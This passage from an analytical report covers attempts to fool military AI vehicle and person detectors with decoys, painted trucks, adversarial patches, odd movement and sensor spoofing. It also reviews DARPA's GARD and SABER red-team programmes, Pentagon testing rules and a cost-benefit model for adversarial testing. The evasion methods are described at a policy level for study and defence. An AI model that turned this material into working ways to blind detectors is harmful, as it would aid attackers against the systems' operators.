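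The decoys can mislead a radar operator as easily as a program. They are also useful when the defender suspects a trick, because letting a real Shahed through is worse than wasting a shot on a fake. Maurin puts the price of a decoy at under $10,000 and a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand dollars or more. At $500,000 a missile, the defender spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine responded with a cheaper interceptor, the Sting drone, which costs about $2,500. Shooting down a $10,000 decoy with a single Sting costs about a quarter of what the attacker spent.

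Russia has tried simpler decoys. At Engels-2 it painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac, near a real one covered in tyres, and at a naval base it made a false submarine with a mock sail. These decoys are meant to cause false positives, and they would fail if the attacker had a second source of information. A painting has no height, casts no shadow, and would not appear as an aircraft in a radar image.

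Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, has seen deception work on people. In January 2025, Maurin faked a radio call for help from a trench that Russian forces might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera revealed who held the trench by showing two soldiers leaving a bunker there to investigate the call, with what appeared to be a prisoner.

Maurin argues from this and other examples that armies should aim their deception at the whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers, not only at enemy commanders. But Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is somewhat more credible because Maurin founded a decoy developer, Fog Defence, and would profit if armies believed the effect was proven. Maurin also expects the advantage to be brief, since a system trained on confirmed fakes will learn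 to label them, which is close to Humphreys's view of the paint.

A decoy is less risky for the truck's owner than a pattern. If a plywood truck fails to fool the drone, the real truck is no worse off, but zebra stripes that fail make the truck easier to see. Decoys may also waste the enemy's time even when the enemy rejects them, because a person or a machine has to examine each one first.

### Missing numbers

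Nobody has published a hit rate for painted trucks. An analyst would need to know how many painted trucks used the roads and how many of them the drones hit, plus the same two numbers for green trucks on the same roads. The count of 130 strikes in May does not separate vehicles by paint, and most of that month had passed before the first photographs appeared. Janes's count of more than 10,000 Hornets over the following summer covers drones used, not trucks hit. Dividing strikes by drones would not give a success rate, because the two counts cover different months and areas, and analysts can confirm only some of the strikes.

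Even a good count might be too small to answer the question. Suppose that 5% of trucks are painted and that drones again hit 130 vehicles in a month. If paint makes no difference, about 6.5 of the 130 should be painted. If it halves the risk of being hit, about 3.3 should be. But even if paint makes no difference, three or fewer would be painted about 11% of the time by chance. The comparison would also be unfair if the Russians painted the trucks that used the most dangerous roads, or fitted the painted trucks with nets and jammers.

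The pictures that reach the public are a biased sample. Russian channels posted pictures of painted trucks that were still intact, and Ukrainian units post successful strikes. A drone that flies past a truck without detecting it produces nothing worth posting. France 24 examined 13 videos of Hornet strikes and found that nine were more than 80 km behind the front. Such videos are evidence of the drone's reach, but they cannot show how many trucks the drones overlooked. A video of a painted truck on fire would prove that the paint does not make a truck safe, but not that the software recognised the truck, since an operator may have picked it out by eye.

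Statements from the two sides add little evidence on whether the paint works. In early June a Ukrainian drone commander, Mykola Kolesnyk, promised that his regiment would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos" whatever their colours. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reported the remark without figures, and the outlet has links to the Ukrainian government. Kolesnyk would have reason to say this whether or not the paint worked, and more reason if it did, because the remark might persuade the Russians to stop using it. The Azov officer's claim on 9 June that Russia had no effective countermeasure has the same weakness, and he was talking mainly about nets and men with shotguns. The Russian bloggers' doubts are somewhat more credible because they criticise their own side, but they had no access to the Hornet's software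 either. One Russian channel put the drone's success rate above 80% without explaining what counted as a success.

The evidence that would settle the question probably exists in Ukraine. If drone units save their video with the boxes the software drew, they could collect every view in which a person can see a painted truck and count how often the software marked it. Doing the same for green trucks at similar distances and in similar light would give a fair comparison, whether or not the drones hit anything. Ukraine has an obvious reason not to publish the result, since it would show Russia whether the paint works.

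## Military test programmes and the case for heavier testing

A military can run tests that outsiders cannot, because it owns the detector, the drone and the recorded video, but it rarely publishes the results. The United States has, however, published programme plans, test rules and audits. These show how little testing of this kind it could do by 2025 and how its policy has changed since.

### Tools for testing a model

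DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called GARD to make models harder to fool. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple scores that might be poor measures of security. GARD looked for defences against broad classes of attack and tested them in scenarios on a virtual testbed.

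DARPA made the GARD programme's testbed, datasets and tools public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). The testbed, Armory, runs different attacks and defences under the same conditions. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox supplies ready-made attacks. A dataset from the research organisation MITRE contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, called techniques for defending trained models "brand new" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

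Engineers could use such tools to attack the drone's truck detector with thousands of altered images overnight, and repeat the attacks after every retraining. A shared testbed also removes some of the confusion caused by teams defining success differently. But it cannot show how a panel on a truck will look through the drone's own camera at 200 m, or whether the operator will notice the truck anyway.

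### From a testbed to a moving vehicle

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would. The team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* states that researchers typically test adversarial attacks under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings.

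Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told companies in a March 2025 briefing that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist" (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). The Pentagon had no test ground for an AI red team, no adequate tools, no tactics and no rules for certifying its members. Bastian illustrated the shortage of tools with a picture from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so the software that GARD had released did not meet the need.

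The programme has two nine-month exercises. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain using cameras, thermal sensors, lidar, radar and satellite navigation, and the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a drone flies a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control, and the red team tries to make the mission fail. Each exercise has four experiments, so the red team can learn from its failures, as a real enemy would.

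Bastian measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle slowed to half its usual speed has a P of 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and a, b and c are weights that add up to 1. R should rise by 40% between the first experiment and the last.

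R can rise without the attack doing more damage. With equal weights, an attack with P = 0.5, T = 0.4 and C = 0.3 gives an R of 2.5. If the team halves the time and the cost, R rises to about 3.5, which meets the 40% goal even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Cheaper attacks matter because more enemies can afford them, but readers of the results will need to see P separately. For the drone exercise, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the score under attack, which would make R fall as the attack got better. P makes sense there only if it compares the mission success rates with and without the attack.

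SABER will also cover many kinds of attack besides patterns on trucks. Bastian's diagram marks eight points at which an enemy could interfere, including the training data, the link from the sensor and the model itself, and an adversarial patch appears at only one of them. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer environment the model runs in is a valid attack. So if the red team stops the drone by first breaking into its software, the result will be little evidence of whether a painted panel could have stopped it.

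The first contracts date from early 2026. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin on 1 February, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No exercise results are public yet.

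The schedule is also a problem, because some of the systems that DARPA had in mind in 2025 could be in service before the exercises end. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, four months of planning come before the first exercise. Based on the contract dates, the ground-vehicle exercise should end between March and June 2027, and the drone exercise between December 2027 and March 2028.

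### Marines in a cardboard box

In the best-known military test of a person detector, US Marines tried to evade it without using computed patterns. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts the test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on an account by Phil Root, then a DARPA official. Engineers spent six days improving a robot's detector while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it without being detected.

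All eight Marines evaded the detector. Two somersaulted for 300 m. Two hid under a cardboard box and could be heard giggling as they approached. Another stripped the branches from a fir tree and walked disguised as the tree. The detector had learned what people look like when they walk, so it did not recognise the Marines.

If the eight attempts were independent, a success rate below about 69% would be hard to reconcile with the result. They were probably not independent, since some of the Marines worked in pairs and all of them could plan together. Scharre's account gives no figure for how often the detector found Marines who approached normally that day, so part of the failure might have been because the detector was weak in general. A guard watching the video would surely have suspected a moving box.

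Even so, the exercise took one day, required no knowledge of machine learning and exposed a failure that testing with a toolbox of computed patterns might never have found. The Marines could also try their ideas against the real detector, which the truck's owner cannot do. The result is good evidence that people can defeat a narrowly trained detector by behaving strangely, but it is not evidence that adversarial patches work in the field.

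### What the Pentagon requires

On paper, US Department of Defense rules already call for adversarial testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, requires survivability and lethality tests of AI systems to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Evasion covers deliberate attempts to make a system give inaccurate results, so it includes the truck's panel. The manual also gives testers access to the training data and the model's technical details, which would allow them to try white-box attacks. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those used in training.

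The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which only offers guidance, lists adversarial testing among the methods for testing autonomous systems during development. The department's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically and calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of this directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

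Such rules need people who can enforce them. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wrote the 2024 manual and independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by saying that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems.

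Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order cut the test office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though the number had risen back to 45 by September 2025. The figures come from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that only 106 of the original posts were filled, so the test office lost somewhat fewer staff than the cut in posts suggests. Its list of programmes to oversee shrank from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled, and the test office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

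GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. One gap was in electronic warfare, which matters for tests of false radar and navigation signals. The office also lost a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. GAO found a risk, but it did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a flaw that testers missed because of the cuts.

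Many AI systems may never reach the office, because the Pentagon has a faster route for buying weapons, the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts using this route, and its staff told GAO that the armed services could use it to avoid operational tests.

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a 9 January memo signed by Hegseth. The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The law requires operational and live-fire tests of major weapons, but the requirement that those tests include evasion comes from the manual. The board could therefore presumably waive the adversarial part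 of a test without changing the legal duty to test.

The strategy still leaves room for testing. One of its projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities", which could easily include an exercise like the Marines'. Another develops simulations for staying ahead of enemies who use AI. But the monthly reports to the department's leaders must cover speed of deployment, and the strategy sets no comparable measure for resistance to deception. If a programme manager delays a drone to test it against camouflage, the reports will show the delay every month, but they will not show weaknesses that nobody looked for.

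### How much to test before fielding

Supporters of broad adversarial testing can point out that a faulty motor brings down one drone, while a pattern that hides trucks from a detector hides them from every drone that carries the same model. An army that had planned an offensive around those drones could lose most of their value at once, and spare drones with the same model would not help.

Supporters of heavier testing can also argue that nobody else will warn the military of a weakness in time, because outside researchers do not have the model and an enemy who finds a working pattern will keep it quiet. The National Academies' 2023 report for the Air Force found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI systems. It recommended putting a senior officer or civilian in charge of the problem and continuing to test systems after they enter service. Bastian's briefing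 two years later suggests that the gap extended well beyond the Air Force.

"Broad" testing has no natural end, because testers can always try more patterns, heights, seasons and sensors, and a model that withstands 1,000 patterns may fail against the next. Fixing one weakness can also worsen another. In the radar experiments by Peng and colleagues, training a classifier to resist added reflectors made it more vulnerable to changes in pixels. An office with 45 civilian posts also has to neglect other work to do this testing.

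Zhang and colleagues at RAND therefore gave the Pentagon narrower advice, which was to ask whether a real enemy could carry out a particular attack in a particular mission, and to replicate published attacks before spending money on defences against them. This is sensible, because they had tried and failed to reproduce some of the published attacks themselves. An agency that funded a defence against every published attack would spend much of its budget on attacks that work only in the laboratory where they were invented. They also favoured measures such as combining sensors, which help against bad weather and ordinary errors even if no enemy ever uses an adversarial patch.

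The advice depends on good judgement about which attacks are realistic. RAND's own estimates about giant patches and repeated detections hold for only some sensors, so testers who relied on them might exclude attacks worth testing. Limiting tests to attacks that enemies have already used would also have excluded striped trucks until the spring of 2026.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. RAND doubts computed patterns mainly because enemies have cheaper ways to hide, which is a reason to test those cheaper ways. A cardboard box costs almost nothing and requires no access to the model, so it is more feasible by RAND's standard than any patch. Both sides should want a trial in which soldiers try to fool the detector with whatever they can find. They disagree about whether to spend months on computed patterns as well, and the answer depends on how often such patterns would work in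 the field.

### Fielding first and patching later

The third option is to send the drone to the troops and repair its weaknesses as they appear, because troops who wait for a perfect weapon have to fight with a worse one or none. The Department of War wants to gather feedback from operators "within days not years" and keep "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Hegseth described the general approach in a speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

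There is good evidence for part of this. In the RAND radar test, retraining restored almost all of the accuracy that corner reflectors had removed. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command used the tyres on Russian bombers to argue that military users should be able to retrain their own models. The battlefield also supplies examples that no test team would think of, such as these tyre-covered bombers, which a test plan written in 2022 is unlikely to have included.

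But before an army can retrain a detector, someone has to notice that it is failing, work out why and collect pictures of whatever caused it. Suppose an enemy pattern goes unnoticed for 200 days and the repair then takes 90. If better software cuts the repair to three days, the pattern works for 203 days instead of 290, a reduction of only 30%.

How quickly an army notices an attack on its image recognition depends on what the attack does. Soldiers discover decoys when they check them, and they are also likely to notice a vehicle that slows down or swerves, as in SABER's first exercise. When the software misses a truck, nothing alerts them, and if the drone has lost its radio link and crashes without finding a target, the army may not even have the video.

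An army can look for such failures by having analysts watch a random sample of the video in which the software marked nothing. If one clip in 500 contained a hidden truck, they would need about 1,500 clips for a 95% chance of including at least one. At 30 seconds a clip, that is less than 13 hours of work, so it would be well worth doing. If only one clip in 10,000 contained a hidden truck, they would need about 250 hours for the same chance. The analysts would also have to compare the missed trucks with ordinary ones, because every detector misses some vehicles even without an attack.

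The 2024 manual similarly instructs programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and testers to support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version of a model. Patched models still need testers because each new version of the detector could lose an ability that the old one had. An army that updates its models every month therefore has to check them every month. Digital attack tools are well suited to this because they can run automatically while the drones are in use.

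The case for patching also depends on the first failure doing limited damage. An army that flies a few drones every day can learn from an early loss, but one that holds thousands in reserve for the first night of a war may use most of them before it discovers the enemy's pattern.

### Rivalry with China

Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The rival American planners usually have in mind is China, which is interested in deceiving recognition systems. *AdvDyn*, which hid people from thermal detectors with foil and switchable panels, came from a team at the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. Writers in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, have discussed "counter-AI" operations against an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power.

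This evidence shows that Chinese researchers are interested in these attacks and skilled at them, but not that China has a working weapon. They publish on this subject partly because it is a busy field of computer science, and they mostly attack the same public detectors as researchers elsewhere. The *AdvDyn* pattern lost much of its effect on a detector that was not used to compute it. If China's forces had successfully tested a pattern against captured American equipment, it would not appear in a journal.

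Rivalry with China can support both heavier testing and faster fielding. If China is working on ways to fool American detectors, an American drone is more likely to meet such an attack, which is a reason to test it first. If China is also fielding its own AI weapons quickly, each month that testing delays American systems may do more harm. Arguments that cite the rivalry only to justify speed leave out the greater risk of attack.

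China's forces seem to have these problems too. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defence experts worried about China's data, sensors and testing. Experts may exaggerate such problems to win funding, and some of the articles are now several years old. Still, the articles are a reason to doubt that China can skip testing and be the first to field weapons that work.

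There is little public evidence of how much military harm a testing delay does, and the strategy gives no estimate. Ukraine's drone strikes suggest a rough upper limit. If tests had grounded its drones in May 2026, Ukraine would have lost up to 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles. The actual loss would have been smaller, since Ukraine could have used other weapons or tested one version while flying another.

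A country at peace has more reason to test weapons before fielding them. Suppose a drone will serve for ten years, war is equally likely to begin at any time, and tests would take three months. War is then about 40 times as likely to begin during the drone's service as during the tests. The delay matters only if war begins during the tests, whereas an undiscovered weakness could matter at any time until someone fixes it. This favours testing first for weapons that are being stockpiled, but speed for weapons that troops need this week. The United States has had both kinds in 2026.

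### A decision with invented numbers

The disagreement can be reduced to a comparison. A test is worth running if

q × p × V > C + D,

where q is the chance that an opponent tries the attack, p is the chance that it works in the field, and V is the loss that a fix would prevent. C is the cost of the test and D is the cost of the delay. All the figures below are invented, to show how the result depends on them.

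Suppose an army is about to field 2,000 drones. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy will try a computed pattern and a 20% chance that the pattern would work if tried. A fix would prevent a loss of $100 million, after allowing for the cost of the fix and the chance that the test misses the weakness. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $10 million. If the test costs $2 million and a month's delay costs $5 million, the army gains $3 million on average by testing.

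| Invented case | Chance tried | Chance it works | Loss prevented | Test plus delay | Average gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 20% | $100m | $2m + $5m | $3m |
| Pattern rarely works | 50% | 5% | $100m | $2m + $5m | –$4.5m |
| Pattern rarely works, but testing causes no delay | 50% | 5% | $100m | $2m + 0 | $0.5m |
| Troops need the drones urgently | 50% | 20% | $100m | $2m + $20m | –$12m |
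| The fix is only half as useful | 50% | 20% | $50m | $2m + $5m | –$2m |

In most of these cases, the delay caused by a test matters more than its price. An army that tests while the factory is still building the drones can therefore justify testing against a fairly unlikely attack.

In the starting case, the test breaks even if the pattern's chance of working, p, is 14%. Published evidence does not show whether the true value is higher or lower. The success rate on production cars was about 7%, and results from outdoor aerial trials ranged from no success to a large fall in a detector's scores. None of these trials involved a military detector, so an army could reasonably put p at 2% or at 40%.

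The chance that an opponent tries the attack, q, is easier to judge for crude methods than for computed ones. Russia has painted its trucks, so q for unfamiliar paint is close to 100% in that war, but nobody has publicly shown that any army has used a computed pattern. V depends on how many drones share the model, whether a person watches the video, and whether retraining would hold up against an enemy who computes a new pattern. The army can estimate C and D itself. The SABER awards of about $4 million each give a rough idea of what it costs to develop attacks and tools over two years, and a single trial with an existing team should cost much less.

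Uncertainty about p can be a reason to test. Suppose, with the other invented figures unchanged, that the army thinks there is a one-in-five chance that some pattern works half the time, and a four-in-five chance that no pattern works at all. A defence against patterns would cost $10 million. The expected loss without it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $5 million, so an army that cannot test should not buy the defence. If a test could tell the two situations apart, the army would buy the defence only when a pattern works. It would then spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $25 million, saving $15 million. There is a one-in-five chance of this, so the average saving is $3 million, and the test is worth running if it costs less than that.

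### Matching the test to the threat

Tests differ greatly in price and in what they measure. An army could test the drone that is looking for the truck in at least four ways.

| Test | What the testers do | What a failure would show | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attack | Compute patterns on the real model and insert them into recorded video | The model has a weakness that someone with a copy could look for | Strange objects and behaviour that the program did not try |
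| Printed patches | Fix patterns and plain panels to vehicles and film them from the drone | The weakness survives printing, distance and the drone's own camera | Other patterns, vehicles, seasons and heights |
| Crude disguise by a live opposing team | Let soldiers try paint, nets, boxes and odd movements | An enemy without expertise could hide from the drone | Patterns that only a computer would find |
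| Sensor spoofing | Send false navigation signals or radar echoes, or dazzle the camera | The whole system can act on false measurements | Patterns that fool the model while the sensors work correctly |

Digital attacks are the cheapest to repeat, and they give the attacker full access to the model and a free choice of colours. If testers still cannot defeat the model, they have less reason to pay for aircraft and printed panels. If they succeed, they still do not know whether the pattern would work outdoors, as the RAND trial with the Jeep showed.

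Trials with printed patches are the only direct test of physical transfer, and doing them well is expensive because a convincing result can take hundreds of varied attempts. A team that flies past one truck on one afternoon will learn almost nothing from a failure. The army has an advantage over university researchers because it can film patched vehicles during exercises it already plans to hold.

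A live opposing team gives quick results, but they depend on who is on the team and what the rules allow. Eight inventive Marines may find a weakness that a tired team would miss. If the soldiers can watch the detector's output and try again, they represent an enemy who has captured a drone. If they get a single attempt without feedback, they are closer to an enemy trying to hide a truck without access to the detector. Running both versions would show how much an enemy gains from a captured drone, a question the published trials leave largely unanswered.

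Testing sensor spoofing requires specialists and a place where false signals cannot disturb anyone else. Combining spoofing and patch results in a single score would hide what needs repair, because retraining the detector would not fix a drone that has the wrong coordinates.

Whichever tests the army chooses, it should withhold some of the disguises from the detector's developers. The 2024 manual already applies this principle to test images. If the developers know that the opposing team will hide under a cardboard box, they can add 1,000 pictures of boxes to the training data and pass the test, but the detector may still miss a Marine disguised as a fir tree.
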